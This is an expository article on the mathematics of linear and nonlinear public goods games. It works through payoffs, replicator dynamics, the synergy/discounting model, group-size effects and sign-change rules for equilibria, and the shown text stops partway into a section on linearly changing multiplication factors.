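# Nonlinear public goods games: how synergy, discounting and changing returns affect cooperation

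## The linear public goods game and how its evolution is calculated

A public goods game is a model of cooperation in groups. Each member chooses whether to contribute to a common pool at a cost to itself. The pool is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Contributors are called cooperators, and the others are called defectors. Economists run the game in the laboratory with money. Biologists use it to model cells that secrete enzymes or growth factors and animals that hunt together, because individuals that don't contribute can still benefit. In the standard, linear version, every contribution adds the same amount to the pool's value. In a nonlinear game, the fifth contribution may add more or less than the first, and the return may also change over time or with the state of the environment. The linear game is the baseline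 for all these variants, and working out its outcome takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Payoffs within one group

In a traditional laboratory version of the game, four people start with 20 tokens each. An experimenter multiplies whatever they put into a shared pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) traces these values to a 2000 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. If all four contribute everything, the 80 tokens become 128 and each person gets back 32, a profit of 12. If one person keeps their tokens while the other three contribute everything, the pool of 60 becomes 96 and everyone receives 24. The three contributors each make a profit of 4, and the free-rider makes 24.

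Evolutionary models usually allow only two choices, paying a fixed cost $c$ or paying nothing. In a group of $N$ players with $k$ cooperators, the payoffs of a defector and a cooperator are

$$P_D(k) = \frac{rkc}{N}, \qquad P_C(k) = \frac{rkc}{N} - c,$$

where $r$ is the multiplication factor. The product $rc$ is the benefit $b$ that one cooperator creates for the whole group, so each member's share of it is $b/N$. With $N = 4$ and $c = 20$, the formulas give the following payoffs for the laboratory value of $r$ and for a much more generous one.

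| Cooperators in the group | Defector, r = 1.6 | Cooperator, r = 1.6 | Defector, r = 6 | Cooperator, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | −12 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | −4 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 | – | 12 | – | 100 |

The table supports two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Reading along a row compares a defector with a cooperator in the same group. The defector is always 20 tokens ahead, for any $r$, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. Reading from a defector's entry to the cooperator's entry one row down shows what happens when a player switches from defection to cooperation while the co-players' choices stay fixed, because the switch adds one cooperator to the group. At $r = 1.6$, a player who switches always loses 12 tokens. At $r = 6$, the player always gains 10, despite still earning less than any defectors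 left in the group.

The change in a player's own payoff is called the gain from switching. In the linear game it is

$$P_C(k+1) - P_D(k) = \frac{rc}{N} - c,$$

which does not contain $k$. A contributor gets back the fraction $r/N$ of their own contribution regardless of what anyone else does. When $r$ is below $N$ that fraction is less than one and defection is the better choice in every situation; when $r$ is above $N$, cooperation is. At $r = N$ the choice makes no difference to the player who makes it.

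A player's switching to contributing also affects the co-players. *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) separates the private gain of the player who switches from the external gain of everyone else, and calls their sum the social gain. In the laboratory example, a new contributor loses 12 tokens and the three co-players gain 8 each, so the social gain is 12 tokens. In general the social gain is $(r-1)c$, which is positive when $r > 1$. So for $r$ between 1 and $N$, each player does best by withholding a contribution that would benefit the group.

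Theorists call this kind of conflict a social dilemma, but they disagree on the definition. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, follow the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On their definition, groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but in any mixed group the defectors do better than the cooperators. The linear game meets both conditions for every $r$ above 1, including values above $N$, where nobody has a reason to defect. Peña and Nöldeke instead require a stable outcome that fails to maximise the expected payoff, which restricts the dilemma to $r$ between 1 and $N$. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) uses the same range. The calculations are the same on either definition. The narrower one seems closer to what most people mean by a dilemma, since it excludes games in which self-interest already leads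 everyone to cooperate.

The names of the parameters vary too. Experimenters often report $r/N$, the "marginal per capita return", which is below 1 in the dilemma, as in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025). *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) uses that name for $r$ itself. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) calls $r$ the "synergy factor", which elsewhere means $w$, the ratio between the benefits that successive cooperators add.

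Because the gain from switching is constant, the linear game can be split into two-player games. Hauert and McAvoy note that in an unstructured population, one round in a group of $N$ is equivalent to each member playing $N-1$ donation games, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit. In the laboratory example, a contributor bears a net cost of 12 and gives 8 to each of three others, which is the same as playing three separate games that each cost 4 and give 8. The same decomposition works for three players, so Perc and colleagues appear to be mistaken in presenting the three-player linear game as one that pairwise interactions cannot reproduce. The decomposition fails when the return is nonlinear, because a sum of pairwise payoffs can only change linearly with the number of cooperators.

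### From one group to a population

Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, replaces the player who reasons about a choice with a population in which successful strategies spread. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes a genetic and a cultural interpretation of this process, neither of which requires the players to understand the game. In the genetic interpretation, payoff determines how many offspring an individual leaves, and offspring inherit its strategy. In the cultural one, individuals copy others who earn more.

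Suppose the population is very large and well mixed, so that chance alone decides who ends up in a group with whom, and let $x$ be the fraction of cooperators. The probability that a player finds $j$ cooperators among its $N-1$ co-players is then binomial:

$$\binom{N-1}{j}x^j(1-x)^{N-1-j}.$$

In groups of four with $x = 1/2$, for instance, a player meets 0, 1, 2 or 3 cooperators with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Cooperators and defectors face the same probabilities. The difference between their average payoffs is therefore an average of the gains from switching. If $d_j$ is the gain when $j$ co-players cooperate, then

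$$g(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{j}x^j(1-x)^{N-1-j}\,d_j .$$

The replicator equation turns this average gain into a rate of change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,g(x).$$

Cooperators become more common when they earn more than defectors on average, and rarer when they earn less. The factor $x(1-x)$ is zero when either type is absent, because an absent type can't reproduce or be imitated.

In the linear game every $d_j$ equals $rc/N - c$, so $g(x)$ has the same value at every $x$. When $r$ is below $N$, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially and cooperation dies out from any starting point short of full cooperation. The average payoff in the population is $x(r-1)c$, so when $1 < r < N$, selection steadily reduces it to zero. When $r$ is above $N$, the ratio grows exponentially and cooperators take over.

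That last result holds even though defectors out-earn cooperators in every mixed group. If $r = 6$ and half the population cooperates, a defector has on average 1.5 cooperators in its group and earns 45 tokens. A cooperator has on average 2.5, counting itself, and earns 75 minus its cost of 20, which is 55. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Hauert and McAvoy explain that cooperators make up for their losses in mixed groups because only cooperators can be in groups where everyone contributes, and only defectors can be in groups where nobody does.

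The threshold at $r = N$ holds only for very large populations. In a finite population of $Z$ players, a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible co-players than a defector has. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) gives a payoff difference for this case that is still the same at every mix of the two types but changes sign at $r = N(Z-1)/(Z-N)$. For groups of four in a population of 100, the threshold is 4.125 instead of 4. The correction becomes large when groups include much of the population.

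### Reading the outcome from the sign of the gain

If the return is not constant, the gains $d_j$ differ and $g(x)$ becomes a polynomial of degree up to $N-1$. For groups larger than five, there is in general no formula for its roots, but the sign of $g(x)$ still determines most of the dynamics. The share of cooperators rises where $g(x)$ is positive and falls where it is negative. A mixed population is at equilibrium where $g(x)$ is zero. The equilibrium is stable if $g(x)$ changes from positive to negative as $x$ increases, because selection then reverses a small shift in either direction. If it changes from negative to positive, selection amplifies the shift and the equilibrium is unstable.

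*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that much of this information can be read from the list $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_{N-1}$. The average gain equals $d_0$ at $x = 0$, because a rare cooperator meets only defectors, and $d_{N-1}$ at $x = 1$. So full defection is stable if $d_0$ is negative, and full cooperation is stable if $d_{N-1}$ is positive. If one of these values is zero, stability depends on the sign of the nearest non-zero entry in the list. The number of mixed equilibria, counted with multiplicity, equals the number of sign changes in the list or is smaller by an even number. A list with one sign change therefore guarantees exactly one mixed equilibrium. The linear game has no mixed equilibrium because its list has no sign changes.

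### Four two-player games

With two players, the list contains only $d_0$, the gain from cooperating with a defector, and $d_1$, the gain from cooperating with a cooperator. If neither is zero, their signs can combine in four ways, each corresponding to a familiar game. In *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, Archetti and Scheuring (2011) obtain all four games from a single payoff matrix by varying how much one cooperator and two cooperators provide. The table applies their scheme to a cost of 20 tokens. The second and third columns give what each contributor adds to the payoff of both players.

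| Game | First contributor adds | Second contributor adds | $d_0$ | $d_1$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 15 | 15 | −5 | −5 | Defection takes over |
| Snowdrift | 30 | 10 | +10 | −10 | Stable mixture at x = 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 30 | −10 | +10 | All defect or all cooperate, depending on whether x starts below or above 1/2 |
| By-product mutualism | 25 | 25 | +5 | +5 | Cooperation takes over |

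Game theorists usually define these games by ranking four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. In this notation, $d_0 = S - P$ and $d_1 = R - T$. When $d_0$ and $d_1$ have opposite signs, the mixed equilibrium is at $x^* = d_0/(d_0 - d_1)$.

The prisoner's dilemma, with $T > R > P > S$, is the two-player counterpart of the linear game with $r$ below $N$. Peña and Nöldeke describe its incentives as greed (the temptation to exploit a cooperator) and fear (the risk of being the only one to cooperate).

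The snowdrift game, with $T > R > S > P$, has greed but no fear. Its name comes from a story about two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Cooperators do better than defectors when rare and worse when common, so the two types coexist at equilibrium. In the table's example, players earn an average of 15 tokens at this equilibrium, compared with 20 if everyone cooperated.

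The stag hunt, with $R > T > P > S$, involves fear but not greed. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner also cooperates, so full cooperation and full defection are both stable (bistability). Cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators exceeds the unstable equilibrium $x^*$.

In by-product mutualism, with $R > T > S > P$, a player's own share of the benefit it creates covers the cost, so cooperation spreads without any further incentive. Some papers, including *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), call this the harmony game. A defector earns more than its cooperating partner, but it would earn even more by cooperating.

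In the table, a constant return makes $d_0$ and $d_1$ equal, so the only possible games are the prisoner's dilemma and by-product mutualism. Coexistence is possible only if the second contributor adds less than the first, and bistability only if the second adds more.

### Why a constant return is doubtful

There are good biological reasons to expect both departures from linearity. Hauert and colleagues illustrate diminishing returns with yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to break down their surroundings into food. The first producer in a group may save the others from starvation, but the food from each further producer matters less, until the cells have all they can use. Their example of rising returns is enzyme-driven reactions whose efficiency can increase more than proportionally with the enzyme's concentration, so that additional enzyme is worth more than the first amount. Both effects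 can occur in the same system. Archetti (2018) argues in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods* that the effect of a biological molecule is generally an S-shaped function of its concentration, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Archetti and Scheuring knew of no linear public good outside laboratory experiments, where the experimenters impose the constant return. This does not prove that none exists, and its strength as evidence depends on how many benefit curves biologists have measured. Researchers often assume a linear return without measuring it. *The Limits of Our Explanation* discusses one case, the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells release enzymes that kill and digest prey. Biologists frequently treat this group predation as a linear public goods game and then look for what stops free-riders, but the return may be nonlinear or may require a minimum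 number of contributors.

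## Synergy and discounting: one parameter, four outcomes

In 2006, Hauert and colleagues proposed a model that covers both rising and falling returns with one extra parameter, the synergy factor $w$. The first cooperator in a group creates a benefit $b$, the second adds $bw$, the third adds $bw^2$, and in general the $j$-th adds $bw^{j-1}$. Sharing and costs work as in the linear game, so the payoffs in a group with $k$ cooperators are

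$$P_D(k) = \frac{b}{N}\left(1 + w + \dots + w^{k-1}\right) = \frac{b}{N}\,\frac{1-w^k}{1-w}, \qquad P_C(k) = P_D(k) - c.$$

The fraction is the standard formula for the sum of a geometric series and holds for every $w$ except 1. At $w = 1$ every cooperator adds $b$, which is the linear game with $r = b/c$. Values of $w$ above 1 represent synergy and values below 1 represent discounting. In this model, "discounting" describes how contributions to the same pool add up, whereas economists usually use it for valuing future rewards less.

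Two examples, both with $N = 5$ and $c = 1$, illustrate the model. In the synergy example, with $b = 4$ and $w = 1.2$, five contributions are worth 4, 4.8, 5.76, 6.91 and 8.29, or 29.8 in total, compared with 20 if the return were constant. In the discounting example, with $b = 6$ and $w = 0.8$, they are worth 6, 4.8, 3.84, 3.07 and 2.46, or 20.2 in total, compared with 30. With a constant return, the synergy example would end in full defection, because $r = 4$ is below the threshold of $N = 5$, and the discounting example would end in full cooperation, because $r = 6$ is above it.

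### Deriving the average gain

Suppose a player has $j$ cooperators among its co-players. If it switches from defection to cooperation, it becomes cooperator number $j+1$ and adds $bw^j$ to the pool. It gets back one $N$-th of that and pays $c$, so its gain from switching is

$$d_j = \frac{b}{N}w^j - c.$$

Averaging the gains over the binomial distribution of $j$ gives

$$g(x) = \frac{b}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{j}(wx)^j(1-x)^{N-1-j} - c,$$

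where $w^j$ has joined $x^j$, and $c$ is unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. By the binomial theorem, the sum equals $(1-x+wx)^{N-1}$. Therefore

$$g(x) = \frac{b}{N}(1-x+wx)^{N-1} - c.$$

The bracket describes how co-players change the value of the player's contribution. Each of the $N-1$ co-players, drawn independently, multiplies that value by $w$ if it cooperates and by 1 if it defects, so the average factor per co-player is $1-x+wx$.

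A mixed equilibrium requires $g(x) = 0$, so $(1-x+wx)^{N-1} = cN/b$. Taking the root of both sides and solving for $x$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{1-(cN/b)^{1/(N-1)}}{1-w}.$$

There is at most one such equilibrium, whatever the group size. The bracket always rises with $x$ under synergy and always falls under discounting, so $g(x)$ can cross zero at most once. The model therefore remains solvable even for groups larger than five.

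### The four regimes

There is at most one mixed equilibrium, so the signs of $g(x)$ at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ determine the outcome. At $x = 0$ the average gain is $b/N - c$, which is positive if $cN/b < 1$. At $x = 1$ it is $(b/N)w^{N-1} - c$, which is positive if $cN/b < w^{N-1}$. The outcome therefore depends on how $cN/b$ compares with 1 and with $w^{N-1}$. The last column of the table applies these comparisons to Hauert and colleagues' parameters, with $N = 5$ and $b = 10$.

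| Condition | Outcome | Two-player counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $cN/b$ is above both 1 and $w^{N-1}$ | Defection takes over | Prisoner's dilemma | c = 3, w = 3/4 |
| $w^{N-1} < cN/b < 1$ | Coexistence at $x^*$ | Snowdrift | c = 1, w = 3/4, x* = 0.64 |
| $1 < cN/b < w^{N-1}$ | Bistability, with $x^*$ as the dividing line | Stag hunt | c = 3, w = 4/3, x* = 0.32 |
| $cN/b$ is below both 1 and $w^{N-1}$ | Cooperation takes over | By-product mutualism | c = 1, w = 4/3 |

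Coexistence requires discounting and bistability requires synergy, but knowing $w$ alone isn't enough to predict the outcome. Defection and cooperation can each take over with either kind of return. For a given cost and benefit, the critical value is $w_c = (cN/b)^{1/(N-1)}$. Raising $w$ past it turns coexistence into full cooperation, or full defection into bistability. (A figure caption in the accepted manuscript leaves $N$ out of this formula. With that version, the paper's own example of dominant defection would count as bistable.)

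The conditions can also be written as thresholds for the benefit-to-cost ratio $r = b/c$. Full defection changes stability at $r = N$, and full cooperation does so at $r = N/w^{N-1}$ (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*). For groups of five with $w = 0.8$, these thresholds are 5 and 12.2, and the equilibrium share of cooperators climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as $r$ rises between them. With $w = 1.2$ the order reverses, and the thresholds are 2.41 for full cooperation and 5 for full defection. Between them, the population can be in either full cooperation or full defection.

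The outcome in the synergistic population therefore depends on its history. If it starts with almost no cooperators and $r$ slowly increases, cooperation can't spread until $r$ passes 5. If $r$ then falls, cooperation persists until $r$ drops below 2.41. Llabrés and colleagues also simulated well-mixed populations of 12,000 players and found excellent agreement with the equations under both kinds of return.

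### What synergy cannot do

The synergy factor $w$ doesn't appear in $d_0 = b/N - c$, because a cooperator surrounded by defectors has no other contributions to combine with its own. It recovers only its share of the benefit from its own contribution. If $b/N$ is below $c$, rare cooperators therefore do worse than defectors however large $w$ is. Strong synergy can make the threshold $x^*$ very low but cannot remove it. In the synergy example, increasing $w$ from 1.2 to 2 lowers $x^*$ from 0.29 to 0.06, and $w = 11$ lowers it to 0.006. A very large, well-mixed population still returns to full defection from any share of cooperators below $x^*$. Crossing the threshold requires something outside this model, such as chance in a finite population or a tendency for cooperators to meet each other.

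Similarly, no amount of discounting can drive cooperation extinct if $b/N$ exceeds $c$, because a lone cooperator among defectors then profits from its own contribution. In the discounting example, $x^*$ approaches 0.045 as $w$ approaches zero, the limit at which only the first contribution has any value.

Hauert and colleagues relate the comparison between $b/N$ and $c$ to an older distinction between strong and weak altruism. A strong altruist has a net loss because its share of the benefit, $b/N$, is less than the cost of contributing, $c$. A weak altruist has a net gain, but a smaller one than the defectors in its group.

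It can be hard to tell which case applies in nature. Sticklebacks approach predators to inspect them, preferably in pairs, and biologists have often treated this as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Hauert and colleagues, experiments had established only that $T > R > S$, meaning that a fish does best by hanging back while its partner inspects, next best by inspecting together, and worst of the three by inspecting alone. The experiments had not established whether $S$ is larger or smaller than $P$, the payoff when neither fish inspects. This determines the sign of $d_0$ and therefore whether the fish are playing a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game.

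### The two examples worked through

The table lists the gains from switching in the two examples.

| Cooperating co-players | Synergy (b = 4, w = 1.2) | Discounting (b = 6, w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +0.38 | −0.39 |
| 4 | +0.66 | −0.51 |

In the synergy example, $cN/b = 5/4 = 1.25$ and $w^{N-1} = 1.2^4 = 2.07$. Since 1.25 lies between 1 and 2.07, the game is bistable. The dividing line is

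$$x^* = \frac{1 - 1.25^{1/4}}{1 - 1.2} = \frac{-0.0574}{-0.2} \approx 0.29.$$

Cooperation dies out if the share of cooperators starts below $x^*$ = 29%, and spreads to everyone if it starts above. Contributing raises a player's own payoff only when at least two co-players also contribute, and below $x^*$ that happens too rarely to make up for the losses. The average payoff is 0 if everyone defects and 4.95 if everyone cooperates.

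In the discounting example, $cN/b = 5/6 = 0.83$ and $w^{N-1} = 0.8^4 = 0.41$. Now $cN/b$ lies between $w^{N-1}$ and 1, which is the condition for coexistence, and

$$x^* = \frac{1 - (5/6)^{1/4}}{1 - 0.8} = \frac{0.0446}{0.2} \approx 0.22.$$

Contributing increases a player's payoff only when no one else in the group contributes. At equilibrium, a player is grouped with four defectors about 36% of the time. The gain of 0.20 from contributing in those groups exactly balances the expected loss from contributing in all other groups.

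### Whether coexistence is efficient

A stable mixture keeps some cooperators in the population, but this doesn't make it good for the group. To measure the shortfall, start with a defector's average payoff, which follows from the same binomial sum as before:

$$f_D(x) = \frac{b}{N}\,\frac{1-(1-x+wx)^{N-1}}{1-w}.$$

At $x^*$ the power equals $cN/b$, and cooperators earn the same as defectors. The average payoff in the population is therefore

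$$\frac{b/N - c}{1-w}.$$

In the discounting example this is $0.2/0.2 = 1$. If everyone cooperated, each player would receive a fifth of 20.2 and contribute 1, for a profit of 3.03. Selection thus maintains cooperation at a level where the population earns about a third of what it could.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, notes that a population at the coexistence equilibrium always earns less than one made up entirely of cooperators. Subtracting the two payoffs confirms this. The difference is

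$$\frac{w}{1-w}\left(c - \frac{b}{N}w^{N-1}\right),$$

and the bracket is positive throughout the coexistence regime, because there a defector gains nothing by joining a group of cooperators in contributing.

The inefficiency arises because players ignore the benefit their contributions bring to others. At $x^*$, a further contribution returns $c$ on average to the player making it, so that player breaks even, but it also gives $c$ to each of the other $N-1$ members. In the discounting example, an additional contribution at equilibrium would give the co-players a total of 4 without changing the contributor's expected payoff.

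Full cooperation isn't always best, though. The average social gain from another contribution is $b(1-x+wx)^{N-1} - c$. If this reaches zero at some $x$ below 1, further contributions reduce the group's total payoff on average. In the discounting example the gain is still 1.46 at $x = 1$, so full cooperation is best. If $w$ were 0.5, the average payoff would instead peak at 1.42, when 72% of the population cooperated, and full cooperation would yield 1.33. Selection would lead to an equilibrium with only 9% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.4, much further below the optimum than full cooperation.

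### How group size changes the outcome

Increasing $N$ has two effects in this model. It dilutes a contributor's own share, $b/N$, because $b$ is fixed. It also gives each player more cooperating co-players for a given fraction of cooperators in the population, which moves the player's contribution further along the sequence $b, bw, bw^2, \dots$. This makes the contribution less valuable under discounting and more valuable under synergy.

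Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, isolate the second effect by studying games in which payoffs don't depend directly on group size. They prove that larger groups lower the share of cooperators at every mixed equilibrium, stable or unstable, as long as the number of these equilibria stays the same. This means less cooperation at a stable equilibrium, but a lower barrier to cooperation at an unstable one. They then add dilution, which can reinforce or counteract the basic effect.

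In the $w$ model, the two effects reinforce each other under discounting and oppose each other under synergy. The table shows how the result changes with $N$ when $b$, $c$ and $w$ keep their values from the two examples.

| Group size N | Synergy (b = 4, w = 1.2) | Discounting (b = 6, w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperation takes over | Cooperation takes over |
| 4 | Cooperation takes over | Coexistence, x* = 0.63 |
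| 5 | Bistability, x* = 0.29 | Coexistence, x* = 0.22 |
| 6 | Bistability, x* = 0.42 | Defection takes over |
| 10 | Bistability, x* = 0.54 | Defection takes over |
| 20 | Bistability, x* = 0.44 | Defection takes over |
| 50 | Bistability, x* = 0.26 | Defection takes over |
| 100 | Bistability, x* = 0.17 | Defection takes over |

Under discounting, cooperation declines steadily as the group gets larger. Once $N$ reaches $b/c$, even a lone contributor no longer makes a profit, and defection takes over.

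Under synergy, the barrier first rises and then falls as group size increases. Dilution dominates at first, but the growing number of cooperating co-players later matters more, because $w^{N-1}$ grows exponentially while $cN/b$ grows only linearly. Hauert and colleagues conclude that smaller groups favour cooperation, in the bistable regime by enlarging the range of starting points that lead to full cooperation. This is correct for the groups in their diagram, which uses $b/c = 5$ and stops at groups of ten. For that ratio, the barrier peaks at $N = 13$ if the game is bistable there, and beyond the peak larger groups have lower barriers.

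With weak synergy ($b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $w = 1.05$), cooperation takes over in groups of up to four. In groups of five to 54, defection takes over because $w^{N-1}$ is smaller than $cN/b$. At 55 members, $w^{N-1}$ exceeds $cN/b$ and the game becomes bistable, but cooperation spreads only if more than 99% of the population already cooperates. This threshold falls to 66% in groups of 100 and 40% in groups of 200.

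When $b/N$ is below $c$, sufficiently large groups are bistable for any $w$ above 1. One sentence in the accepted manuscript of Hauert and colleagues' paper reverses this, placing bistability below a critical group size and defection above it, but the inequalities in the same paper give the correct order. The proposed critical size, $1 + \log(cN/b)/\log w$, also depends on $N$, so it isn't a fixed threshold for groups of different sizes.

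The prediction that very large groups help synergistic cooperation relies on contributions becoming more valuable without limit. In a group of 100 with $b = 4$ and $w = 1.2$, the last contributor would add about 280 million, which no enzyme or hunting party can deliver. Constant synergy is a reasonable approximation only over the range in which returns are still accelerating, so the prediction shouldn't be extended to group sizes beyond it. Returns that eventually level off need a different benefit curve.

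Random variation in the return can also make the effect of group size on cooperation reverse as groups grow. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) examines groups that face synergy or discounting at random. In its numerical examples, increasing group size first promotes cooperation, then suppresses it, and finally promotes it again.

The calculations so far give every group the same size. Peña (2011), in *Group-size diversity in public goods games*, lets the size vary around a mean $\mu$, with cooperators and defectors equally likely to join groups of any given size. A randomly chosen individual is more likely to be in a large group than a randomly chosen group is to be large, simply because large groups have more members. This exactly offsets the smaller share $b/N$ that each of those members receives, and the average gain becomes

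$$\frac{b}{\mu}\,E\!\left[(1-x+wx)^{N-1}\right] - c,$$

where $E$ denotes the average over group sizes. For any positive base other than 1, the power is a convex function of $N$. By Jensen's inequality, its average is then greater than its value at the average group size. Variation therefore increases the gain from cooperating under both synergy and discounting. It has no effect in the linear game, where the base is 1.

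The effect can be large when group sizes are very uneven. Suppose 90% of groups have two members and 10% have 32, so the mean is still five. In the synergy example, the barrier falls from 0.29 to 0.19. In the discounting example, the equilibrium share of cooperators rises from 0.22 to 0.41. Peña points out that group sizes in many animal species are heavily skewed, so models that use only the average may underestimate cooperation.

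### Extensions with more than one mixed equilibrium

In the basic model, the gains $d_j$ either rise or fall steadily with $j$, so they can change sign at most once. Hauert and colleagues describe two extensions in which this is no longer true. Both change only defectors' payoffs.

In the first, defectors compete with each other for their share of the benefit. Their payoff becomes

$$P_D(k) = \frac{b}{N}\,\frac{1-w^k}{1-w}\,u^{N-1-k},$$

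where $u$ is between 0 and 1 and the exponent is the number of other defectors in the group. A smaller $u$ means fiercer competition. The paper's illustration has $N = 3$, $b = 3$, $c = 1.1$ and $u = 0.5$, for which the gains from switching are

$$d_0 = -0.1, \qquad d_1 = w - 0.6, \qquad d_2 = w^2 - 1.1.$$

Without competition, $d_1$ would be $w - 1.1$ and the other two gains would be the same. Competition reduces the payoff from defecting only in groups that have both a benefit and more than one defector. It can't affect $d_0$, because a group without cooperators produces no benefit, or $d_2$, because a lone defector has no one to compete with.

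At $w = 0.9$, the gains without competition are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.29, and defection takes over. With competition they are −0.1, +0.3 and −0.29. The gains now change sign twice, and solving $g(x) = 0$ gives an unstable equilibrium at 0.15 and a stable one at 0.65. Cooperators still can't invade when rare, but if they start above 15% of the population, they settle into coexistence with defectors, which can't happen in the basic model when $b/N$ is below $c$. This pattern appears for $w$ between about 0.81 and 1.05. At higher values full cooperation becomes stable, and the game has the ordinary bistability between full defection and full cooperation.

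The second extension gives the two types different factors: $w$ still applies to cooperators, but defectors receive $(b/N)(1-v^k)/(1-v)$. Hauert and colleagues suggest that this could happen if cooperators and defectors were in different physiological states and differed in how efficiently they used the resource. With $N = 3$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.9$, the gains are

$$d_0 = 0.1, \qquad d_1 = w - 0.9, \qquad d_2 = w + w^2 - v - 0.9.$$

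If defectors benefit strongly from additional cooperators, with $v = 1.8$, coexistence continues until $w$ reaches about 1.22, whereas in the basic model it would end below $w = 1$. If defectors gain little from additional cooperators, with $v = 0.2$, a new combination of outcomes appears. At $w = 0.7$ the gains are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.09, which produce a stable equilibrium at 0.21 and an unstable one at 0.81. Cooperators always invade when rare, but they remain a minority unless a disturbance pushes their share above 81%, in which case they take over completely.

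Hauert and colleagues thought that the two-factor model could have as many as $N-1$ mixed equilibria, several of them stable. Peña and colleagues later proved that the maximum is two for any group size. The difference between successive gains, $d_{k+1} - d_k$, is proportional to $w^{k+1} - v^k$. It is positive when $w > (v/w)^k$, and since the right-hand side only rises or only falls with $k$, the difference can change sign at most once. The gains therefore change direction at most once, so they change sign at most twice. This allows at most two mixed equilibria, with at most one of them stable. Reaching $N-1$ equilibria takes a more flexible model, such as one that assigns a separate value to each successive contribution.

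Llabrés and colleagues obtain two mixed equilibria without treating cooperators and defectors differently. In their model, players play games of two sizes, each with its own synergy factor. If both games are synergistic or both are discounting, the average gain only rises or only falls as cooperators become more common, and the usual four regimes remain. If one is synergistic and the other discounting, the average gain can fall and then rise. Full cooperation can then be stable alongside a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With discounting in pairs ($w = 0.5$) and strong enough synergy in groups of three, this happens even when only a tenth of the games have three players.

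## Thresholds, S-shaped benefits and other forms of return

The synergy factor $w$ makes each contribution worth a fixed multiple of the one before, but many returns don't follow that pattern. A hunt may fail unless enough animals take part to surround the prey, and many biological molecules have S-shaped effects. Analyzing these cases requires a method that works with any sequence of gains from switching.

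### How sign changes limit the number of equilibria

The average gain $g(x)$ is the sum of the gains $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_{N-1}$, each multiplied by a binomial probability. This makes it a Bernstein polynomial with the gains as its coefficients. Peña and colleagues used properties of these polynomials, known from approximation theory and computer-aided design, to replace the often lengthy proofs that earlier authors had worked out game by game.

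The rule that the gains must change sign at least as often as there are mixed equilibria comes from Descartes' rule of signs. Let $y = x/(1-x)$, the ratio of cooperators to defectors. Dividing $g(x)$ by $(1-x)^{N-1}$, which is always positive in a mixed population, gives

$$\frac{g(x)}{(1-x)^{N-1}} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{j}d_j\,y^j .$$

This is an ordinary polynomial in $y$, and its coefficients have the same signs as the gains. Descartes' rule of signs therefore limits the number of positive roots. Each mixed population corresponds to exactly one positive $y$, so the same limit applies to mixed equilibria.

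Suppose a group of three has the gains −3, +7, −3. The polynomial is $-3 + 14y - 3y^2$, with roots at $y = 0.23$ and $y = 4.44$, which correspond to cooperator shares of 0.18 and 0.82. The average gain is negative below 0.18, positive between the two values and negative above 0.82, so the lower equilibrium is unstable and the upper one is stable. If contributing costs 3 more, the gains become −6, +4, −6. They still change sign twice, but $-6 + 8y - 6y^2$ is negative for every $y$, so there are no mixed equilibria and defection takes over.

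With two sign changes, then, the outcome depends on how high the average gain rises between its two negative ends. A second property of Bernstein polynomials helps here. The slope of the average gain is

$$g'(x) = (N-1)\sum_{j=0}^{N-2}\binom{N-2}{j}x^j(1-x)^{N-2-j}\,(d_{j+1}-d_j),$$

which is itself a Bernstein polynomial, with the differences between successive gains as coefficients. If the gains rise and then fall, these differences change sign once, and $g(x)$ has a single peak. It's enough to find the peak and check whether it lies above zero. Sequences with three or more sign changes are harder. If the signs run +, −, +, −, there may be one stable mixture or two, and the signs alone don't settle which.

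### A multiplication factor that changes in a straight line

Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplication factor depend on the number of contributors. It is $r_1$ when one member contributes and $r_N$ when all do, with a straight line in between:

$$r(k) = r_1 + \frac{k-1}{N-1}(r_N - r_1).$$

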